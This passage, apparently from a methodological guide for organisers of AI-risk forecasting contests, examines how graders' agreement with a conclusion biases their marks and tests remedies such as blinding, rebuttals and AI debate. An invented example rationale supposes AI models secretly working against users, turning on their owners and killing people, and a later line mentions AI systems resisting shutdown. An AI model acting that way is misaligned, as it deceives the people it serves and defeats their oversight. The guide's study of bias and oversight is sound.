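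Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic and 5.33 for neutral ones. The link between attitude and number of premises held after the researchers controlled for topic, profession, gender and date. They suggest that pessimists may have felt they needed to argue at greater length. Whatever their view of the conclusion, graders who like thorough arguments could therefore slightly favour pessimistic rationales, while graders who distrust long chains of reasoning could score them slightly lower.

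The confound is probably modest. The gap between the two sides is less than half a premise, and within a topic both sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. But arguments with similar premises can be structured differently. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, gave three independent lines of support for his claim that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable, so the conclusion could still hold if one failed. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, argued in a single nested chain that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. If those structures are typical of the two sides, a grader who prefers independent lines of support has a fair reason to mark optimists higher. Two speakers are too few to establish that, and podcast guests speak off the cuff, while contest entrants have time to revise.

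An organiser can count the premises and words in each entry and add both to the regression. If β₂ shrinks considerably, style explains some of what looked like an effect of agreement. The rest isn't necessarily bias, because word and premise counts describe style only crudely.

Mirrored pairs avoid the problem by giving both sides the same structure, but that structure may suit one side better. Koçak and colleagues found that about two thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 19% concerned present facts. A pair that contains only facts graders can look up would leave out most of what the camps dispute. Speakers also left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions, so writers of mirrored pairs should check both versions for unstated premises.

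### Readiness to approve or loss of judgment

A grader may too readily approve rationales for conclusions they agree with, as Wolfe and Kurby's students did, or may lose the ability to tell good rationales from poor ones when they like the conclusion. The organiser can correct the first bias fairly easily by adding or subtracting points, but no adjustment can recover the information missing from the marks in the second case.

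Signal detection theory, which Wolfe and Kurby used, tries to separate the two. It assumes that each rationale leaves the grader with an impression of its strength. Good rationales make a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The grader approves a rationale when the impression exceeds some cutoff. The grader's ability to tell good from poor is

d′ = z(share of good rationales approved) − z(share of poor rationales approved)

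where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the grader can't tell them apart at all. Take these invented results:

| Graders | Good rationales approved | Poor rationales approved | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the conclusion | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1.03 |
| Reject the conclusion | 60% | 22% | 38 points | 1.03 |

An ordinary linear analysis compares 30 with 38 and finds that agreement has damaged the graders' judgment. According to signal detection theory, both groups judge equally well, but those who agree have a lower cutoff. Their gap is smaller because percentages have less room to rise above 90% than around 50%. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that collecting more data doesn't correct this error and only makes researchers more confident in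 it.

A reanalysis of 22 syllogism studies with 993 participants found that believable conclusions did not generally make people worse at telling valid from invalid arguments, although the effect on a given person depended on their reasoning ability. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation of the asymmetry that Evans and colleagues found, which is that belief weakens reasoning. The asymmetry is still present in their first experiment, where the pooled percentages give a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones, though pooling answers from different people can distort d′.

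Trippas and colleagues show that the simplest form of the method is the same as a probit regression, which calculates the right-hand side of an ordinary regression equation and predicts the probability of a "yes" as the area under a bell curve to the left of that value. If graders give yes-or-no verdicts, the organiser can keep the terms in the equation above and change only the type of regression. For marks out of 10, an ordered version of the model uses nine cutoffs instead of one.

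A simpler measure for marks is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen poor one. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, a study of how well people tell verified from unverified conspiracies, uses it because it draws on the whole rating scale. If a grader gives three good rationales 8, 7 and 5 and three poor ones 6, 4 and 3, the good rationale scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area is 0.89. Adding a point to every mark leaves the area unchanged. Calculating it separately for rationales on each side of the debate shows whether a grader ranks one side less accurately.

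The choice of analysis can change the result. Deans-Browne and Singmann reduced six-point ratings to two categories, applied signal detection, and found, to their surprise, that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A linear model of the same ratings showed no interaction between belief and quality. They suggest that the results differ because signal detection doesn't assume a straight-line relationship. Reducing ratings to two categories also discards information, since a change from 3 to 4 can move a rating into the other category while a change from 4 to 6 has no effect.

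Both analyses found that agreement raises ratings, and they differed only on people's ability to judge quality. An organiser should therefore choose the analysis before seeing the marks, run the other one as a check, and treat β₃ as unknown if the results conflict.

A grader may approve an agreeable rationale because they lower their cutoff for it or because it seems stronger to them. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, show that the usual signal detection model fits both explanations equally well. Researchers who report a lower cutoff have usually assumed in their model that the cutoff moves. Singmann and Kellen think this assumption is implausible because people don't tend to change their cutoff from one item to the next. Reminding graders to apply one standard might help if the cutoff moves, but it will do little for graders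 who already apply one standard to rationales that seem stronger than they are.

### How many graders and rationales

A small test that finds no agreement effect may only show that the test was small. Suppose a panel has n graders from each camp, and each grader marks m rationales, half of them high-risk and half low-risk. If a grader's marks vary by σ points for reasons unrelated to leniency, quality or agreement, the standard error of the agreement effect is about

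σ × √(2 / (n × m))

With σ at 2 points, which is a guess that an organiser should replace with a figure from a pilot, the 95% margins of error are:

| Graders in each camp | Each marks 2 rationales | Each marks 8 rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±2.1 points | ±1.0 |
| 10 | ±1.3 | ±0.7 |
| 20 | ±0.9 | ±0.5 |
| 50 | ±0.6 | ±0.3 |

Five graders from each camp who mark two rationales each could probably detect a 3-point effect. But if that panel showed no effect, the true bias could still be as large as 2 points in either direction, and a bias of 1 point can decide a prize. With fewer than about ten graders from each camp and only two rationales each, the test is informative only about very large effects. Testing whether agreement matters more for weak rationales is harder, because it compares two agreement effects, each based on half the marks, which doubles the margin of error.

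The second column is also optimistic because it assumes that every mirrored pair produces the same bias. If the true agreement effect varies between pairs by about 1 point, an average over four pairs will have a margin of error of at least a point, however many graders there are. With a single pair, an organiser can't tell how much the effect varies, and the result applies only to that pair.

Judd and colleagues show that the same ceiling limits other comparisons. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether graders notice the difference between four good rationales and four poor ones. If the difference is half a standard deviation, and 30% of the variation in marks comes from differences between individual rationales, then by their formula the chance of detecting it never exceeds about 20%, even with thousands of graders. With 32 rationales it can reach about 70%. Researchers often miss this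 limit because they think only about the number of people.

Rules of thumb for sample size don't transfer well from other fields. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 items. Ten graders marking 24 finalists produce 240 marks. The effect of agreement on ratings is probably much larger, relative to the noise, than the differences in reaction time that such experiments look for, so a grading exercise should need fewer observations. It is safer to simulate the planned exercise with invented graders and a known bias, and count how often the analysis detects that bias. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* is a tutorial with code for this.

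Reading time usually limits how many rationales a study can use, since a grader can't mark dozens of ten-page ones carefully. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing the participants into groups that see different items. If 30 graders can each mark 15 rationales, splitting them into three groups of ten with separate sets tests 45 rationales instead of 15. Each group needs graders from both camps, or differences between the sets will look like differences between the camps.

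## Hiding the author, the probability and the conclusion

Blinding means hiding the author, the stated probability or the conclusion from graders, who can't favour a conclusion they don't know. An organiser can remove a name in seconds and a probability with a little editing. Hiding the conclusion is harder, because graders must mark the rationale in pieces or mark its method before they see the result. The best evidence on blinding comes from scientific journals, whose referees also judge how well someone reasoned while seeing what that person concluded.

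### Names and affiliations

A famous author's name can greatly improve reviewers' opinion of a paper. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes an experiment in which a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review one manuscript by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and an early-career colleague. When the journal named Smith as the corresponding author, 59% of those who sent a review recommended accepting the paper or asking for minor changes. The figure was 24% when the journal hid the names and 10% when it named the colleague instead.

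Hiding authors' names seems to do little harm. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports on a conference where reviewers rated 530 submissions both with and without the authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with more senior coauthors, and their ratings predicted eventual publication no better than the blinded ratings did.

Hiding the author's name addresses reputation, which is a different problem from belief bias. A grader who dislikes the idea of a 20% risk will dislike it just as much in an anonymous text. Names matter a little for belief bias, because most graders who see Yann LeCun's name on a rationale know which side it supports before they start reading, but without the name they would still find out by the last sentence.

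Reviewers also often work out who wrote an anonymous paper. According to Boudreau, blinded referees identified the author in about 46% of cases in a trial at the American Economic Review, and about a quarter of blinded reviewers did so in two trials at medical journals. Computer scientists seem to do worse. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three conferences to guess who wrote the papers, and 74% to 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Few people write about AI catastrophe, and they tend to repeat their arguments in public, so graders would probably recognise many of these writers.

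Language models make it easier for graders to check a hunch about who wrote an entry. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11%, but random guessing would have achieved 20%, which is the better comparison. The model lost its advantage when the other four candidates worked on very similar topics. It then narrowed the field to 2.78 names on average, and these included the true author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for the same number of names picked at random. The model dates from 2024, and current ones may do better. An organiser should ask graders not to run entries through a chatbot.

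### The stated probability

An organiser can replace the probability in a rationale with a blank so that graders can't compare it with their own estimate. A concerned grader whose estimate is 20% then can't prefer a rationale for 30% to one for 3% merely because 30% is closer.

Graders can usually still tell which way an argument leans after its probability is hidden, since an author who spends three paragraphs on how AI could kill people is rarely arguing for a probability as low as 0.1%. They may also be able to guess the size of the missing number from words such as "remote" or "alarming". If the author multiplied several probabilities together, the organiser has to remove all of them, because a grader could multiply them to recover the result.

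Graders may also guess different numbers for the hidden probability. A sceptic who assumes the author said 50% may mark down a rationale that actually argued for 3%. Readers also differ on whether a rationale for 2% is alarming or reassuring, and once the number is hidden, the organiser can no longer tell which conclusion a grader had in mind.

### The same methods with different results

Hiding the conclusion would help most if knowing it changes how people rate the reasoning. Mahoney (1977) tested this directly in *Publication Prejudices*, the experiment MacCoun mentions, in which reviewers more often noticed a mistake when they disliked the results. Mahoney wrote a paper about an invented study of whether rewarding young children for an activity makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Behaviourists firmly denied that it does, so Mahoney sent the paper, with no author named, to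 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal. Sixty-seven replied.

Every referee saw the same introduction and methods. To turn a welcome result into an unwelcome one, Mahoney swapped the labels and data for two of the three groups of children. Another set of referees saw no results and heard that the editor would assess those separately. These are their average marks on a scale from 0 to 6:

| | Welcome result | Unwelcome result | No result shown |
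|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed the mistake | 3 of 12 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Referees' marks for identical methods differed by 1.8 points, or 30% of the scale, depending on the result. The paper mistakenly described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Referees who saw results had a second chance to notice the mistake because their table listed 12 children, so the number who noticed it in the group without results is not quite comparable.

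The experiment was small, and Boudreau points out that chance differences between referees could have produced much of the gap. Mahoney also inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for. Referees who saw no results gave marks for methods that did not differ reliably from those of either other group. The study is good evidence that a result can change how people mark a method, but weak evidence about the size of the change.

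Mahoney also found that referees agreed with each other about the methods far less than they expected. They predicted a reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. Marks from referees who saw no results varied about as much as the others'. Hiding conclusions may therefore remove a lean toward one side but still leave marks that are mostly noise, so each rationale needs several graders.

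### Positive results and null results

Later trials mostly compared a positive result with a null result (no clear effect). A preference for positive results isn't quite belief bias, because scientists on all sides of a question may share it. But these trials show whether the result affects marks for the method, which doesn't depend on the result.

*Journal bias*, in Science News, describes a trial that the orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold's team ran with more than 200 reviewers. The trial used two versions of a manuscript, one of which reported a positive result. Both had identical methods sections and five planted errors. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. They rated the methods 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, and found an average of 0.41 and 0.85 errors respectively. Mahoney found the same pattern in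 a much smaller sample.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, gave 480 economists short descriptions of studies. In one, $8,000 of student aid raised the share of students completing a degree by either 6.6 percentage points or 1.1, a null result, with the same margin of uncertainty. Economists rated the quality of studies with null results 37% of a standard deviation lower and thought them 14 percentage points less likely to be published. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did. In a follow-up, PhD students and early-career researchers rated the null results as much less precisely estimated, although the descriptions gave the same precision for both versions, so even a narrow question didn't stop the result from affecting their judgment.

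The main evidence on the other side comes from *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026), which asked 687 academics and 113 students to rate an abstract about test anxiety on a seven-point scale. Academics who rated it as a journal submission gave the version with a significant result 3.55 and the version without one 3.54. Larger samples raised ratings, so people were paying some attention to the method. *The Null Result Penalty* may have found a different result because it used several studies with policy stakes, while few people have strong feelings about whether personality explains test anxiety. The two studies also sampled different professions, which could explain it too. According to Discover Magazine, earlier experiments with dummy submissions generally found larger effects than the one in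 *Metascience on Peer Review*, so the early figures may be too high.

Reviewers may not know that a result has influenced them. Augusteijn and colleagues cite an older trial in which reviewers were three times less likely to reject a manuscript if its result was statistically significant. Those who rejected a version without a significant result often believed they had done so because of the study's design, which was the same in every version. A grader's sincere explanation of a low mark is therefore poor evidence that the argument's conclusion did not affect the mark.

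### Judging the method first

Some journals decide whether to publish a study before it is done, based on reviews of the research question and planned method. More than 300 journals offered this format, called a Registered Report, by late 2021. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that 56% of the main results in 71 Registered Reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* gives 66% for Registered Reports and the same 4% for ordinary articles. It also describes a study in which researchers who didn't know which format each paper used rated Registered Reports as good as or better than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria.

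Reviewers' preferences can't explain the whole gap. Authors choose the format and may use it for hypotheses they doubt. They also discard null results themselves. *The role of results in deciding to publish* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2023) surveyed authors and found that they were more likely to write up significant findings. Still, the format shows that reviewers can judge a method without its result and that they accept many studies whose results turn out to be unexciting.

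Forecasters who enter a contest have usually settled on a probability already, so a pilot at the journal BMC Psychology is a closer model. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes how editors and reviewers first assess a finished study's rationale and methods with the results removed. For a rationale about AI risk, the equivalent would be a description of which past cases the forecaster compares AI to, what evidence would raise or lower the estimate, and how the forecaster combines these.

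Hiding the probability keeps it from influencing graders, but a forecaster can still choose a method because it gives the number they wanted. An organiser could collect the plans first and ask for the probabilities weeks later, though most forecasters would already know roughly what number their plan would give. Graders may also supply their own conclusion when none is shown. One of Mahoney's referees who saw no results wrote that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse. Others found it unpleasant to review a study without its results.

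### Redacting a rationale

Here is another invented rationale:

> At the safety institute where I work, we have caught AI models secretly working against their users. I think there's an 80% chance that AI systems will run most large companies by 2060. If they do, I think there's a 50% chance, given our tests, that some of them will turn against their owners. If that happens, I think there's a 40% chance that they will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Multiplying these gives 16%. I add 4 points for dangers I haven't thought of, so my estimate is 20%.

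The organiser hides the author by cutting the mention of the institute and changing "we have caught" to "tests have caught". Graders still see the full conclusion, but they can no longer give credit for first-hand knowledge or wonder whether someone who works on AI safety has a reason to find danger.

To hide the probability, the organiser has to take out six numbers:

> In tests, AI models have secretly worked against their users. AI systems will probably run most large companies by 2060. If they do, the test results suggest that some of them may turn against their owners. If that happens, they may kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. I raise my estimate of the risk to allow for dangers I haven't thought of.

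Most graders would still guess that the author is worried, because the text opens with misbehaving models and makes an allowance for unknown dangers but none for unknown safeguards. A sceptic could have written the same text, though, since the two camps would disagree only about the numbers, which the organiser has removed. For example, a sceptic might give the three steps probabilities of 80%, 5% and 2%. Their product is 0.08%, and an allowance of 0.02 percentage points for unknown dangers brings the total to 0.1%.

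This rationale is also better than many others because of its numbers. The author gave each step its own probability, multiplied them correctly and said how much of the total was a guess. Someone who listed the same steps and then guessed 20% would produce almost the same redacted text and get the same mark. With the numbers hidden, graders also couldn't object that a few laboratory tests don't justify 50%.

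To hide the conclusion, the organiser can split the text into cards and give each grader only some of them. For one card, a grader might rate how credible it is that AI systems will run most large companies by 2060. For another, a grader might rate how strongly the test results, if true, support the claim that such systems would turn against their owners. Neither card alone shows which side the author is on, since a sceptic might raise the same point to answer it.

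The last step can't go on a card, because "they kill a tenth of humanity" is the conclusion. It is also the weakest step, since the author gives no reason for the 40%. Only a grader who saw that step could notice the missing reason, and that grader would know the author's subject and probably the author's side. Graders also couldn't check how the steps fit together. For example, if the 50% already allows for owners who switch a system off in time, the author may have counted the same safeguard again in the 40%.

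Marking in stages recovers some of these losses. Shah (2023) describes in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* how a theoretical computer science conference hid authors' names until reviewers had submitted a first review, then revealed the names and let them change it. A contest organiser can do the same with the conclusion. Graders mark the redacted text, submit the mark, then read the full rationale and add a separate mark for how the author reached the number. (They should still answer separate questions about credibility and support at each stage.)

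The organiser keeps both sets of marks. Suppose that after seeing the full text, concerned graders raise their first mark by 1 point on average and sceptics lower theirs by 1.5, so the gap between the camps grows by 2.5 points. Some of the change may be fair, because a sceptic has only just seen the unsupported 50%. Graders should therefore give a reason for any change. If the reasons are vague, or the same gap opens on mirrored pairs whose numbers are equally well supported, the organiser has grounds to rely on the first mark.

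### Asking graders to guess the side

An organiser can test whether the redaction worked by asking graders, after they have marked each rationale, which side its author is on. The question should be specific, such as "Does the author put the risk above or below 1.6%?", where 1.6% is the midpoint in log-odds between 20% and 0.1%. Every grader should have to guess, because if they can decline, as reviewers in peer-review studies often can, a low number of correct guesses may only mean that few people tried.

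If the redaction hides the side completely, graders should be right about 50% of the time. Suppose that a share k of guesses rest on a real clue and are correct, and the rest are coin tosses. The share of correct guesses is then

c = k + (1 − k) / 2

which gives k = 2c − 1. If graders are right 75% of the time, about half of their guesses rest on a real clue.

The 50% benchmark assumes that the entries are evenly split between the two sides. If 18 of 24 rationales argue for high risk, a grader who always answers "above" will be right 75% of the time without reading anything. The organiser can correct for this by calculating the success rate for each side separately and averaging the two. That grader would score 100% on one side and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%.

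Small tests are not very informative. With 24 rationales split evenly between the two sides and one guess for each, pure guessing scores between about 30% and 70% in 19 tests out of 20. As with marks, testing more rationales helps more than adding graders, because a phrase that gives away the author's side to one grader will probably give it away to the rest.

Wrong guesses about an author's side also matter, because a biased grader reacts to the conclusion they think the author reached. A sceptic who mistakes a concerned author for a fellow sceptic may mark them too generously. So it is worth checking whether marks correlate with the guessed side as well as the true one. But a correlation with the guessed side doesn't prove that the guess came first, because a grader who thinks a rationale is good may then assume that its author agrees with them.

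Ideally the organiser would run the test before the contest, with people who won't be on the panel, and ask them what gave the author away. A favourite phrase or a citation to the author's own work is easy to remove, but features of style, such as the argument's length, are much harder to disguise. If testers still get the side right nine times out of ten after a second round of cuts, the organiser should show graders the full rationale, because the cuts are removing the author's calculations and giving almost no protection from bias.

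## Instructions, counter-arguments and debate

If graders can still tell which side a rationale is on, an organiser can try to change how they read it. Telling them to be fair seems to do little. Asking them to imagine the opposite conclusion has worked better in experiments. Showing people both sides has helped them answer factual questions about COVID-19 and technology. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on graders of rationales about AI catastrophe.

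### Telling graders to be fair

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, reran a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each preferred whichever invented study agreed with them. According to *How to get people to overcome their bias*, they told one group to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror. This group favoured its own side as much as the original participants had. They told another group to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. This second group didn't rate the studies they agreed with any higher, and their views didn't become more extreme. In a parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again corrected more bias than a request for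 fairness did.

Asking graders to be fair may fail because people think they already are. *Bias in bias recognition* found that people regard others, but not themselves, as biased by their prior beliefs. Graders who see no bias in their own marks see nothing to correct, but asking them about the opposite result gives them something specific to check.

Recruiting open-minded graders may not solve the problem either. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews studies in which people's open-mindedness scores were almost unrelated to the size of their myside bias, including when they evaluated arguments. This conflicts with the Finnish study of fallacies, where open-mindedness was one of the best predictors of good ratings, so an organiser shouldn't count on open-minded graders to be less biased.

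Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review other ways to make people judge more carefully. They found little evidence that paying people reduces bias. Accountability looks more promising. In one experiment, groups choosing an employee considered more of the applicants' 16 attributes, and did so more consistently, when they expected to write a letter explaining how they had decided. An organiser could tell graders that they will have to explain their marks to a grader from the other camp.

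### Asking about the opposite conclusion

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 1984 result. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the 1979 experiment, which didn't include the instruction. The case for considering the opposite therefore rests partly on its success with other biases. For example, people are less overconfident about their answers to trivia questions after listing reasons they might be wrong. Axt and To call the strategy widely successful.

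Some effects of considering the opposite are small. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the method on anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on later judgments. Among participants who had seen a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered the stated chance of using the same supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. It also lowered some of their ratings of the supplier but not others, and the reported differences are statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

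Axt and To suggest, among other possible reasons why the method works, that people who think of an opposing possibility may become less certain and move towards the middle. Suppose a panel has an agreement effect of 3 points and a quality effect of 2. If every mark moves halfway towards 5 out of 10, these effects shrink to 1.5 and 1. The bias is smaller, but so is the difference between good and poor rationales, and the ranking is unchanged. An organiser who tries the method should therefore check that graders still separate good rationales from poor ones.

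Reversing a rationale is also harder than reversing a study. A study's result can be changed without changing its method, but a rationale that cites AI systems resisting shutdown would need different premises to reach a low estimate. A grader could instead ask, "If equally strong evidence had pointed to 0.2% instead of 17%, would I give the same mark for support?" These percentages are the two conclusions of the mirrored pair that starts from 2%. The question should apply only to the mark for support. The organiser can show graders a worked example of such a pair during training, but should leave that example out of any test for bias.

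### Producing arguments and evaluating them

Graders who consider the opposite still have to think of the objections themselves, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued people do badly. *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) summarises their account, in which people reason in order to persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. On this account, people mostly produce arguments for what they already believe but are fairly good at judging other people's arguments. If this account is right, an organiser should get objections from people who reject a rationale's conclusion and leave graders to evaluate them.

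The rating experiments that Hedrih describes count against the claim that people evaluate arguments well, because agreement affected ratings more than quality did. But people may be able to evaluate arguments well and still give unfair marks, as Wolfe and Kurby's students did when agreement lowered their threshold for accepting both sound and unsound arguments. Part of the dispute is also about terminology, since Mercier and Sperber use "myside bias" only for the arguments that people produce.

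Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues simulated scientists who choose between two rival theories by exchanging arguments. The biased scientists were more likely to produce arguments that favoured their own theory or attacked the other one. Communities of biased scientists did worse than unbiased ones. Biased communities did better when everyone shared a filter for weak arguments, or when equal numbers started on each side. An organiser can imitate both conditions with a common scoring sheet and a balanced panel. But the simulated scientists were biased only in producing arguments, so the simulation didn't test whether exchanging arguments helps people who also evaluate them unfairly.

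### Two AI debaters or one adviser

Experiments on AI debate test what happens when the debaters, rather than the judge, supply the objections. Researchers developed the method to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. They judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The judges gave an answer before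 and after each of the 896 sessions. These are the percentages they got right:

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 |

Debate's lead over the single adviser was not statistically significant among sceptics (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both sceptics and mainstream judges. Its lead differed between the groups because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

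A single adviser swayed judges quite easily. Judges switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued against their wrong answer, and 51% of the time when it argued against their right answer. Someone who reads one persuasive rationale with no reply is in a similar position. With two debaters, mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% with one adviser.

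Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence but only 33% of those given with high confidence. Graders who have argued about AI risk for years probably resemble the confident judges. The two groups with different general views on COVID-19 differed in accuracy by only about 2 points before the debates, so the experiment provides little evidence about a panel whose camps start far apart.

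### People and weaker AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human decisions about little-known technologies such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the technology. Each participant then either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser left it at about 50%.

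The gain is statistically significant but fragile. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people read these debates, so the margin of error around 57.6% is about 10 points either way, and the judges may have ended up no better than chance. They also started 10 points below the people who had a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues asked another group about a related fact that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which is also not reliably above chance.

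Debate had mixed effects on AI judges weaker than the debaters. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs. Among judges with false beliefs, debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. So the same debates could strengthen a false belief in one model and weaken it in another.

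Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably had most of the facts already, while the human participants did not. Debate may therefore help a panel of AI-risk specialists less, since they will have met most of the objections before. A rebuttal might do more for a grader who knows machine learning but has read little about AI safety.

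Showing both sides can also reduce trust in an answer without making people more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model whose own answer was right three times out of four, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. Those who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying their odds on it by about 3 instead of 5, and did better when the model was wrong. Overall, they got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference could be chance, and their Brier scores were worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). The chance of a £6 bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy, in line with Axt and To's doubts about paying people to be less biased.

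### Accuracy and fair marks

Unlike a contest about AI catastrophe, all of these debate experiments had an answer key, though Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, which no domain experts verified. The experiments show that two-sided arguments can improve people's accuracy on factual questions, but not that such arguments make scores for reasoning fairer.

A judge can pick the correct answer and still rate the arguments unfairly. Suppose one debater defends a true claim with irrelevant reasons, while the opponent argues carefully for a false one. A judge who picks the true claim is right, but a judge grading the reasoning should give the opponent the higher mark. The researchers asked their judges which answer was right, not who had argued better, so a judge who ignored both arguments and relied on good background knowledge would have scored well.

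An organiser could test how rebuttals affect marks by giving half the graders in each camp mirrored pairs with rebuttals and the other half the same pairs without them. If rebuttals make marks fairer, the agreement effect should be smaller among graders who see them, while the difference between good and poor rationales should remain. The test needs a large panel. With 20 graders from each camp marking eight rationales each, and the same assumptions as before, the margin of error for the difference between the two agreement effects is about 1 point.

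### Pairing each rationale with its best rebuttal

The organiser can ask several people who reject a rationale's conclusion to each write a short rebuttal of the same length. To limit bias in choosing the best one, the organiser can ask people who accept the conclusion which objection they find hardest to answer. Rationales for high and low risk should go through the same procedure.

Poor counter-arguments can do harm, as those in AI Impacts' poll may have done. But giving graders objections can be as practical as asking them to invent their own. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared the two approaches on people who had read about an invented study. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, and another was given three ready-made ones. The paper recommends supplying ready-made arguments as an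 effective technique.

A rebuttal should mostly help with weak rationales that graders like. It gives agreeing graders the objections that, if Edwards and Smith are right, they didn't look for. Opposing graders have probably thought of those objections already. If they have marked a strong rationale too harshly, they need to see an answer to their objections, which the author can supply in a short reply. These invented marks show how this might work if everything goes well:

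| What graders read | Agreeing graders | Opposing graders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rationale alone | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Weak rationale and rebuttal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Strong rationale alone | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Strong rationale and rebuttal | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Strong rationale, rebuttal and reply | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A rebuttal could also widen the gap, because opposing graders might treat it as confirmation of their view and lower their marks further. The order of the texts may matter too. Carro and colleagues made their debaters argue simultaneously because earlier research had found that judges favour whoever speaks second. A reply gives the author the last word, so every entry needs one.

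When a rationale comes with a rebuttal, graders are marking how well it withstands criticism as well as how well its author reasoned. Two equally good rationales can then get different marks because one faced a stronger critic. The organiser can reduce this luck by drawing every entry's critic from the same pool, but can't remove it.

Graders should treat new facts separately from flaws in the text. If a critic points out the missing step in the invented rationale about power grids, that flaw should lower the mark for support. If the critic instead cites a new safeguard that lets operators disconnect AI systems from the grid, the argument's steps are as good or bad as before. The new fact may change a grader's estimate of the risk, or the credibility of a premise, but it shouldn't lower the mark for support.

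Graders can therefore mark twice, as with a redacted text, first on the rationale alone and then on the whole exchange. A contest that rewards an author's reasoning could use the first mark and treat a lower mark after the rebuttal as a sign that graders had missed something. A funder deciding whether to rely on the argument would probably care more about the second mark.

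## Choosing a balanced panel and combining its scores

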